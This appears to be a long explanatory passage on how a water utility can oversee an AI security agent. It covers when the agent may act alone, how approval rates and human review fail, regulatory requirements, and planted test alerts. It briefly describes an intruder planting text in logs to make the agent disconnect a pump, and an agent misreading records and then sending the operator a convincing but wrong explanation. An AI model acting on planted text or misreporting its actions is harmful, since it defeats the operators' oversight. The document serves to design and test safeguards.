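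The two models can also share errors. If both treat an unfamiliar laptop as strong evidence of an attack, the second will approve the first one's false alerts. If the first describes a hostile change as "probably part of the rollout", the second may accept that description and hide the alert. The second model should examine the original records before it sees the first one's explanation. Like a human cross-check, the second model needs at least one source that the first didn't use, even if the model comes from another company.

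Spot checks would find these mistakes too slowly. If the second AI hid 4,000 alerts and ten of them concerned a real attack, an analyst who checked 100 at random would have only a 22% chance of seeing any of the ten. Analysts could improve the odds by checking a few alerts from every group and every critical machine instead.

Grouping alerts is therefore a safer job for the second AI than hiding them. An alert in the wrong group is still on a list where a person may notice it, while a wrongly hidden alert will be found only if somebody searches for it. Fixed rules should keep any alert about a change to a pump or chemical-dosing controller on the main screen, whatever the second AI concludes. The AI can sort the other alerts and propose a common cause, such as "300 alerts match tonight's rollout; two do not". The operator can then start with the two exceptions while an analyst confirms the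 rollout by phone.

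## Dividing decisions between the agent and the operator

In a process plant, a person usually gets the first chance to correct a problem, and automatic equipment takes over if that fails. A defence agent complicates this division because it can act too, for example by disconnecting a laptop or a pump controller. The utility has to decide which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person.

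### How much protection an operator provides

Safety engineers treat each safeguard as a protective layer that has some chance of failing when needed. To estimate how often an accident will happen, they multiply the yearly rate of the triggering event by each layer's probability of failure. The operator's response to an alarm is one of the first layers. Later layers, such as relief valves and automatic shutdown systems, work without a person.

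Engineers typically assume that an operator fails one time in ten. According to AIChE, that figure applies only if the action is simple and well documented and the signs that it is needed are clear and reliable. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009) adds that the operator must be trained, have more than 20 minutes to respond, and always be monitoring the process. It allows a failure rate of one in 100 if staff have drilled the response until it is automatic, but plants rarely achieve this. If any of the normal conditions is missing, engineers do not count the operator's response as protection.

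In exida's worked example, a vessel loses its cooling water once every two years. The process design fails to contain the problem 1% of the time, the operator fails 20% of the time, and the relief valve fails 7% of the time. Any material that escapes has a 30% chance of catching fire. The expected number of fires a year is

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.000021

The next table repeats the calculation for other operators. The 50% row uses AIChE's estimate of how unreliable an operator's response can easily become with a poor alarm system.

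| Operator fails | Fires a year | One fire every |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of the time | 0.0000105 | 95,000 years |
| 20% | 0.000021 | 48,000 years |
| 50% | 0.0000525 | 19,000 years |
| Always | 0.000105 | 9,500 years |

A plant that assumes its operator will fail to respond to 10% of alarms, but overloads the operator so much that any response is unlikely, will have ten times as many fires as it calculated. Its automatic protection will also have to shut the plant down ten times as often. exida estimates that a shutdown at an oil refinery loses more than $1 million of production an hour.

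The utility's operator has 28 minutes to respond to a tampered pump controller, which satisfies exida's time condition. But only one alert in 112 is true, so the signs are far from clear and reliable, and the utility shouldn't claim any credit for the operator. Suppose an intruder tampers with the controller once every ten years, and an independent level switch on the tank fails one time in 100. If the operator fails one time in ten, the tank would overflow once in 10,000 years. If the operator is too overloaded to respond, it would overflow once in 1,000 years. Without the switch as well, it would overflow once in ten years.

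### Four arrangements for the agent

The utility can choose a different arrangement for each class of action:

| Arrangement | What the agent does | If the operator never responds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report only | Sends the alert and its evidence | Nothing happens |
| Propose and wait | Prepares a specific action for approval | Nothing happens |
| Act unless stopped | Announces an action and carries it out after a countdown | The agent acts |
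| Act, then report | Acts at once and tells the operator | The action stands until somebody reverses it |

These arrangements work differently when the operator is overloaded. If 20 proposals sit unread, the agent is in effect report-only, however carefully the utility designed the approval screen. If the 20 messages are countdowns, the agent will carry out all 20 actions, because the operator will not have read them in time to stop any.

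The right choice depends on the predictive value, the cost of a wrong action, the cost of delay and how easily somebody can reverse the action. Let *p* be the predictive value, *W* the cost of acting on a false alert, and *D* the extra loss from waiting for a person when the alert is true. If the person would decide correctly, letting the agent act at once is better when

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*W*

At the utility's current 0.9%, the ratio is 111 to 1, as before. At the 43% that a system such as AIDA might achieve, delay would have to do only 1.3 times as much damage as a wrong action. An action that somebody can undo in a minute has a lower *W*, because it does less damage when it is wrong.

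### Isolating an office laptop

Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop costs $50, for half an hour of an employee's time and a call to the help desk. If 43% of alerts are real attacks, immediate isolation is worthwhile when waiting for a person would cost more than about $66 per real attack. An intruder with a few extra minutes could copy passwords and move to other machines, which would cost far more than that to clean up, so the agent should isolate the laptop first and then report what it did.

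At 0.9%, the break-even figure is about $5,550. Some attacks might justify that, but 111 employees would lose their connection for every real intruder, and they would soon demand that the utility switch off the agent.

Even with a better predictive value, the permission needs limits. It shouldn't cover control-room computers or the on-call controls engineer's laptop. It should also end after, say, five isolations in an hour, and the agent would then go back to proposing actions. Otherwise, a faulty model update that produced 28 false alerts every ten minutes could disconnect most of the office before anyone noticed.

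### Cutting off a pump controller

Wrongly cutting off a pump controller might cost $20,000, because a crew has to visit the station and part of the town may lose water pressure. Suppose an overflow costs $100,000, and the operator fails to respond in time to prevent it for one true alert in ten. Waiting for the operator then costs an average of $10,000 per true alert. The next table uses these invented costs and a predictive value of 43%.

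| Situation | Average saving per alert from acting at once | Average cost per alert of wrong cut-offs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator fails one time in ten | $4,300 | $11,400 |
| Overloaded operator always fails | $43,000 | $11,400 |
| Overloaded operator, but a level switch fails only one time in 100 | $430 | $11,400 |

Waiting for a competent operator is the better choice. A level switch removes nearly all of automation's apparent advantage when the operator is overloaded, without cutting off any healthy controllers.

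The savings also overstate the benefit of letting the agent act. Disconnecting the controller wouldn't stop a program that an intruder had already changed, and it might leave the operator without readings or remote control of the pump. The agent should therefore propose disconnecting the controller, tell the operator to switch the pump to manual first, and wait for a decision.

Cutting remote access to the whole site is less drastic, provided the pumps can switch to local control by themselves. The agent could do this after a ten-minute countdown unless the operator cancels, for example because a contractor is halfway through installing a program. With the 12-minute lag, the countdown would end at minute 22 of the intruder's 40, in time to stop the attack even if the operator never opened the alert.

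### When most of the alerts are true

Manzey and colleagues suggest automating the response when most alarms are true and nobody can cross-check them. Most of their participants acted on nearly all such alarms, so having a person decide added delay but little judgement. This argument applies well to the laptop.

It is weaker for the pump, because the experiment treated both kinds of mistake as equally costly. At a predictive value of 90%, the utility's figures would favour an immediate cut-off if there were no level switch, because it would save an average of $9,000 and cost an average of $2,000. But if the pump supplied a hospital and a wrong cut-off cost $200,000, the average cost would rise to $20,000 and waiting would be better. The plant's operator can also usually check an alert against tank levels and pump speeds, so one of the conditions for automating often isn't met.

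A true alert can also lead to the wrong action. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) point out that an AI agent handling equipment faults in a simulated chemical plant may identify a fault correctly and still choose a response that brings on an emergency shutdown sooner. Predictive value measures how often the agent's alerts are true, so the utility also needs to know how often the agent's proposed remedies would help.

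### What analysts kept for themselves

*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, published in September 2026, describes an AI agent that could investigate and recommend but not act. Two doctoral researchers worked as junior analysts in a large university's SOC for about 14 months and built the agent based on the work they saw. It ran on the SOC's own hardware. It could look up logs, device records and the reputation of internet addresses, then draft a report with a verdict and a recommended action. All its tools were read-only, so it couldn't disable an account or close a ticket.

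Experienced analysts could use the companion during the last four months. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* examines 108 tickets from six of them, 100 of which came from three people. They hardly used it at first, and only three of the tickets date from the four weeks before the researchers added screenshots of the pages the companion consulted. Analysts could check a screenshot quickly, whereas the companion might have invented a written claim. By the final four weeks, the companion was handling about 48% of the SOC's tickets.

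| Part of the companion's draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept it |
| --- | --- |
| Some or all of the text | 91% |
| Verdict | 67% |
| Recommended action | 69% |

The last figure overstates agreement about actions. On 38 tickets the companion had called the alert benign, so there was no action to reject. Analysts deleted the recommended action on 34 of the other 70 tickets, or nearly half. They never added a stronger one. In two cases they deleted the action because somebody had already disabled the user or the network had already blocked the traffic.

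Many of the disagreements depended on local knowledge. The companion was uncertain about 15 alerts for a service that gives outsiders a path to a private machine. Analysts closed all 15 as benign because they knew that students on a university network often set up such connections. An agent allowed to act on its recommendations could have disconnected people for ordinary behaviour.

The study doesn't show that the analysts were right, because nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, and the analysts chose which ones to give the companion. Their estimates of the time saved, roughly 30% to 50%, rely on their memory of how long the work took by hand. The three main users' median times per ticket were 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, including interruptions. One said towards the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." People still made the final decisions, but more and more of their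 evidence came from the agent.

### What approval rates can show

The propose-and-wait arrangement is common in AI programming tools, which ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the longer plans the agent presents.

If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The gap between the approval rates for requests and plans doesn't prove inattention either, since a plan contains many more choices that a user might reasonably dislike.

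The utility would have to compare its approval rate with the predictive value of its alerts. If the predictive value were 0.9%, an operator who approved 97% of proposed cut-offs would almost always be responding to a false alarm. If it were 97%, that approval rate would be about right, though the operator might still be approving the wrong cut-offs.

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid professional testers provides better evidence. Partway through each person's session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 people, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Turan's simulation assumed a similar decline.

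The same commands also went to auto mode, an automatic check that decides whether to block each action. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, and the reviewers caught only six of the 116 it missed. As a second layer behind the automatic check, the reviewers failed about 95% of the time, compared with the 10% that process engineers usually assume for an operator.

The test may understate how careful people are with their own work, since the testers used an artificial environment. Anthropic also sells the tool, and the post doesn't report how many harmless commands the automatic check blocked in this comparison. The result still suggests that a stream of routine approvals is a poor safeguard. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include changes to a pump controller. The utility should reserve approval requests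 for a few such actions and use fixed rules for routine ones.

### What CISA and the EU ask for

In voluntary guidance from December 2025, CISA and its partners advise organisations to limit AI's active control of operational technology without a person in the loop. They warn that an AI system that directly influences control can make a problem worse before operators notice. Where AI does change control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and other points at which a person can intervene. They also want operators to know how an AI system's false positives compare with the base rate of real events.

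CISA prefers designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent way in. An agent that only reports can work this way, but one that cuts off controllers needs a route into the network, which an intruder might also use. A utility that wants automatic cut-offs should therefore send the agent's commands through a separate gateway that accepts only a short list of them.

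Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems only. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and halt it in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. At the utility, for example, telling the operator about automation bias would not reduce the 202 alerts a day.

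These requirements don't apply yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), they take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include safety components of water supplies, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

A utility in the EU might not have to comply even then. The explanatory text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* does not count components intended solely for cybersecurity as safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's draft guidelines also list cybersecurity monitoring of energy grids as out of scope. A report-only agent at the water utility looks very similar to the system in that example, which alerts security staff and operates independently of the technology that controls the grid.

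An agent that can cut off a pump controller is harder to classify. Its purpose may still be cybersecurity, but it no longer operates independently of the plant. The amended definition of a safety component, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) ties a "safety function" to the provider's intended purpose. The utility should get legal advice before it gives the agent that power, and it would be sensible to provide a working override and stop control however the agent is classified.

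### Why the agent cannot be its own shutdown system

The accident calculation multiplies failure rates, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. Two independent layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in 100. If the utility's agent both detects attacks and responds to them, it still misses one in ten, because it can't respond to an attack it hasn't noticed.

An agent that misreads a maintenance record may disconnect a healthy controller and then send the operator a convincing explanation. An intruder who can plant text in the logs might cause this deliberately, stopping a pump without gaining access to it. A level switch wired directly to the pump's motor responds to the water level rather than to logs, and engineers can test it by raising the float.

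Adding a second AI to approve the first one's actions may not provide the missing independence. Vyas and Mercangöz tested this in their simulated plant with four language models and 20 combinations of equipment faults. Without any agent, 18 of the 20 combinations stopped the plant. With agents using the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped 13 times when nothing checked their actions and 15 times when a language model judged them. Fixed rules, which checked whether the evidence and operating procedures supported each action, reduced the number to seven.

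With the other three models, agents whose actions were checked in some way had between five and eight stops. The agents dealt with faults, not intruders, and the models were small, so the numbers won't carry over to the utility. But the plant's design is worth copying. The agents could adjust equipment as an operator would, but they couldn't bypass any of the plant's 11 automatic safety functions.

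Some emergencies need a last layer of automatic protection however good the agent is. In four of the 20 cases, all involving a loss of cooling, the researchers found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant running. The utility should look for similar cases among its own hazards and give each severe one separate automatic protection. A level switch can prevent an overflow but can't detect a dangerous dose of chlorine, so the utility also needs an analyser that can stop the dosing pump.

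## Testing whether the oversight works

After choosing its alerts and dividing the decisions, the utility still needs to test whether its operators would stop an attack. Plants regularly audit their alarm systems, but mostly by counting alarms, which measures the load on operators and reveals very little about how well they respond.

### What an alarm audit finds

Auditors often start with the ten most frequent alarms, because a few badly set ones can cause most of the noise. VanCamp describes a common pattern in which ten of many thousands of sources produce about 80% of all alarms. If the top ten's share is above 20%, that strongly suggests nuisance alarms, or routine messages that shouldn't be alarms at all. The IChemE Safety Centre is stricter and rates anything above 5% as poor. The share is most useful when measured over a period without upsets.

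Standing alarms, which stay on because their condition persists, can reveal idle equipment, unfinished repairs or outdated settings. Software that counts them from the event log needs both the start and the end of each alarm, so it can miss one that began before the audit period or hasn't cleared yet. Operators can also shorten the list of standing alarms by suppressing an alarm without fixing its cause, so auditors need to read the list of shelved and suppressed alarms too.

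The number of alarms at each priority shows whether engineers left alarms at the default priority or rated them by the worst imaginable outcome instead of the direct one. But even if exactly 5% of a system's alarms are high priority, they can be the wrong 5%.

Surveys and interviews can uncover alarms that operators distrust or don't understand, but people don't always know how well they are doing. In the SOC test by Moosmann and colleagues, neither analysts' expertise nor their self-confidence reflected how accurately they explained their decisions.

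A review after an upset compares the alarm log with what operators did, so it can show whether they saw the important alarm and used it. According to Hunter and colleagues, investigators of the explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia found that the plant habitually ran beyond its alarm limits. Running this way would barely raise the alarm rate, because an alarm that never clears is counted only once. However, reviews cover only the upsets that somebody noticed.

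Hunter and colleagues argue that if a site measures only its alarm load, its confidence in operators may rest on "little more than assumption". Their review tool follows each critical alarm through five stages: noticing it, keeping it in view, diagnosing the cause, planning a response and carrying it out. This tool is closer to what the utility needs, but it assesses the alarm's design and doesn't test the operator.

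With AIDA's four alerts a day, the utility would meet every alarm-rate target and have an empty queue even if the operator closed all four unread.

### Six measures for a defence agent

The utility therefore needs measures of the agent's alerts and of what people do with them.

| Measure | Failure it can reveal | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of true alerts, by class | One class is nearly always false | A single intrusion can produce many true alerts |
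| Distribution of lag | Some alerts arrive after the deadline | Alerts that never arrive have no recorded lag |
| Age of alerts in the queue | Operators can't keep up | Closing alerts unread empties the queue |
| Decision time | Operators are rushing, or can't find the evidence | A quick decision may be a good one |
| Overruled verdicts, and how many the operator got right | Operators accept the agent's mistakes, or reject its correct verdicts | Nobody rechecks the verdicts that operators accepted |
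| Attacks found by other means | The agent or the operator missed them | None may turn up because nobody looked |

The utility has to define each measure carefully. Suppose an operator opened ten alerts after five minutes each, and an eleventh has waited unopened since yesterday. The average wait of the opened alerts is still five minutes, so the utility should also report the age of the oldest unopened alert.

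Overruling is the easiest measure to misread, because operators can be right nearly every time they overrule the agent and still miss many of its mistakes. Suppose they overrule it on 10 of 100 alerts, and a later investigation finds that they were right 9 times. If the investigators also recheck the other 90 alerts and find 8 wrong verdicts that the operators accepted, the operators caught only 9 of the agent's 17 mistakes. The utility therefore has to reinvestigate a sample of the verdicts that operators accepted, including those where the agent judged an alert harmless.

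When an attack that the oversight process missed is discovered, someone should trace it back through the records to find out why. The agent may have raised no alert, the screening system may have hidden the alert, or an operator may have dismissed it, and each failure needs a different fix.

### Why people miss rare targets

An operator who opens every alert may still fail to recognise the real one. When people search for something that seldom appears, they miss a larger share of it, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This differs from the cry-wolf effect, in which people don't examine every case.

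In the main experiment, which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005, people searched pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans and answered whether a target was present. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers suggested that people who keep correctly answering "nothing here" give up sooner and sooner, until they stop before they would have found a target.

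Fleck and Mitroff offered a different explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They asked 20 people to look for a tool among 3 to 18 everyday objects, and let half of the participants press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Pictures with a target | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
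| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Rarity had no significant effect on people who could correct themselves. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many of the misses came from answering too fast, and that people had often noticed the target. They doubted that the effect explained missed cancers, because radiologists take 30 to 90 seconds over an image instead of two or three.

A hospital study six years later still found that radiologists missed a much larger share of cancers when cancer was rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 specialists over nine months. Even with these cases, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer, and the specialists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All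 six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

The sitting had a different share of cancers from the clinic, and the radiologists also knew it was a study. The researchers argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is persuasive, but other differences may still have affected the results.

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) reports the closest experiment to security work. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell at an increasing rate as attacks became rarer. The sample was small (33 students, according to the security company Kaspersky), and a participant at the 1% rate would have met only three attacks, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect occurs with emails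 than of its exact size.

As automation removes more attacks, people become more likely to miss the ones that remain, which Sawyer and Hancock call a "prevalence paradox". At the utility, this risk depends on which alerts a person reads. Without screening, only 0.9% of alerts are true, which makes them about as rare as the targets in Wolfe's harder condition. With AIDA, 43% are true, so rarity should no longer be a serious problem at the operator's console.

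It would become a problem for the SOC analyst who spot-checks the alerts AIDA hid. At the published error rates, only about one in 3,500 of them would concern an attack. In a phone game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The analyst would have minutes per alert and better tools, so the percentages won't carry over. Still, the utility shouldn't assume that an analyst who reads a hidden attack alert will recognise it.

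### Planting known test cases

Real weapons are rare in passengers' bags, so airports test screeners with software called threat image projection. It inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags a suspected threat, the software immediately shows whether it was a test. It also records each hit and miss. In the EU, screeners whose scores fall below a threshold must take extra training.

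In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software placed a threat in 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which it sent people through with real prohibited items. Screeners who scored better on the planted tests were also better at catching these people. An earlier study had found only a modest correlation of this kind in one dataset and none in another, so the newer result is useful support for planted tests.

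Scoring one operator fairly takes many planted alerts. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the tests were hard enough for screeners to miss more than 10%. They advise at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person. By the standard formula they used, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 tests and reaching 0.9 about 390. At one test a week, 390 tests would take more than seven years. The utility should therefore use planted alerts to judge its oversight arrangements, not to rank or discipline operators.

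Planted cases may also improve detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which students searched for rare letters, with extra targets added by the researchers. The students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In one experiment, the hit rate for the letter planted most often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Most of the benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common, though feedback on their performance also helped.

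But when the researchers planted only one of two target letters, people got no better at finding the other. Similarly, if a utility always plants a changed pump program, its operators might get better at spotting changed pump programs but no better at noticing a strange outside connection.

Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen. The main reason to plant tests at the utility is therefore to measure detection, though they may also improve it.

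The tests also change what they measure. If the utility copied the airport's rate without screening its alerts, it would plant about six test alerts a day. The share of alerts that looked real on investigation would rise from 0.9% to 3.7%, and the tests would take up one of the operator's six hours. Any improvement might disappear once the tests stopped.

### When operators learn to recognise the tests

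People can catch a planted case that looks artificial without using the skill it is meant to test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 test images. The screeners judged that 34% of the images either had visible flaws, such as a gun that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an unrealistic situation. Screeners could learn to look for these flaws instead of for weapons, which would raise their scores while making security worse.

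Planted mammograms were easier to disguise. No radiologist told Evans and colleagues that one had stood out. But the researchers had to invent names, dates of birth and record numbers for every case and keep the results out of the hospital's official records, a process they call challenging.

A planted cyber alert is harder still, because the operator is supposed to check it against other sources. If the alert reports an unbooked change to a controller, and the contractor says on the phone that it was routine work, a careful operator will correctly dismiss the test. The testers therefore also have to prepare the contractor and the work diary. They must never put a false gauge reading on a live screen, so any test that needs one should run on a simulator.

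On the live console, the test should end when the operator records a decision, before anyone touches a pump. The software can then reveal that the alert was a test, as the hospital's software did when a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. A supervisor who knows about the test should be able to cancel it if a real alert arrives. An operator might still dismiss a real attack as "probably another test", so operators must treat every alert as real until the software identifies it as a test.

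Exercises away from the console avoid many of these problems. The six alerts that Moosmann and colleagues used are a good model because they varied in cause, difficulty and required background knowledge. One was a scheduled security scan that looked suspicious until the analyst found the scanning machine in the equipment list. If analysts write down their reasons, reviewers can tell sound decisions from lucky ones. However, people in an exercise know they are being watched and usually expect attacks. Judging by the hospital's 12% and 30%, this could make their performance look much better than it normally is.

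### How many tests are enough

If an operator catches all 20 planted attacks, the true miss rate could still be quite high. Let *m* be the chance of missing any one attack. The chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *m* at which such a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time, which gives

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 tests this is 13.9%. The next table also shows what a single miss does to the limit.

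| Planted attacks | Missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 29 | 0 | 10% |
| 46 | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 1 | 5% |

A perfect score on 29 tests would be enough to support the usual assumption that an operator fails one time in ten, but a perfect score on 20 would not. Waiting for real attacks instead could take far too long. If the utility had only two hostile sessions a year and the agent flagged 90% of them, it would take about 16 years to collect 29 true alerts.

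The calculation assumes that every test has the same chance of a miss and that one result doesn't affect the next. The utility would learn little more from twenty copies of the same scenario than from one. The calculation also assumes that the tests are as hard as real attacks, that operators don't recognise them, and that the testers fixed the number of tests in advance rather than stopping after a good run. If several operators share the tests, the limit applies to their average miss rate. For example, if one of five operators missed half of all attacks and the others missed none, the average would be 10%.

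### An acceptance test for the utility

The utility could run the following test before it relies on the agent, using the deadlines it has already worked out.

| Condition | What the testers do | What counts as a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal load | Plant one realistic attack alert a day for 29 days, across all shifts | Operators choose the right action in time on all 29 |
| Flood | On a simulator, send 300 alerts about a software rollout in an hour, with two hostile changes among them | The crew deals with both changes before their deadlines, and a second person joins when a third alert is waiting |
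| Late alerts | On a simulator, deliver an alert about the contractor's login 12, 45 or 85 minutes after the event | The operator cuts remote access at 12 minutes, switches the pump to manual at 45, and stops the overflow at 85 |

The planted alerts should cover every class of action, arrive at unpredictable times and vary in difficulty. Observers should record when the operator opened each alert, which independent source the operator checked, what they decided and why. Observers should also count interventions on harmless alerts, because an operator who switched every pump to manual could pass a test containing only attacks.

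During the flood test, ordinary process alarms should continue alongside the alerts, and one of these alarms should need a prompt response. Otherwise, a crew could pass by neglecting the plant. Some of the late alerts should carry an outdated instruction to test whether the operator notices when the event occurred.

The simulator tests provide less statistical assurance than the planted alerts. If five crews each passed two floods, the ten successes would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 26%. Ten tests are enough to expose a serious weakness, but not to justify removing the level switch on the tank.

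Planted alerts also bypass the agent, so the utility needs to stage attacks on a copy of its network to test detection and alert delivery. If the agent catches 90% of those attacks and operators respond correctly to 90% of the alerts, only 81% of attacks get the right response, even if every alert arrives in time.

When a test fails, the records should show what to repair. If the operator opened the alert too late, the cause is probably lag or workload; if they opened it promptly but dismissed it, the problem is probably the evidence or the cross-check. The utility should make the repair before running a fresh set of tests. Operators who miss 10% of attacks have about a 5% chance of passing the 29-alert test by luck, and repeating the test up to five times without making the repair would raise their chance of passing at least once to 21%. A model update should also trigger a new test as part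 of management of change, because the operators will have learned their habits from the old model's alerts.
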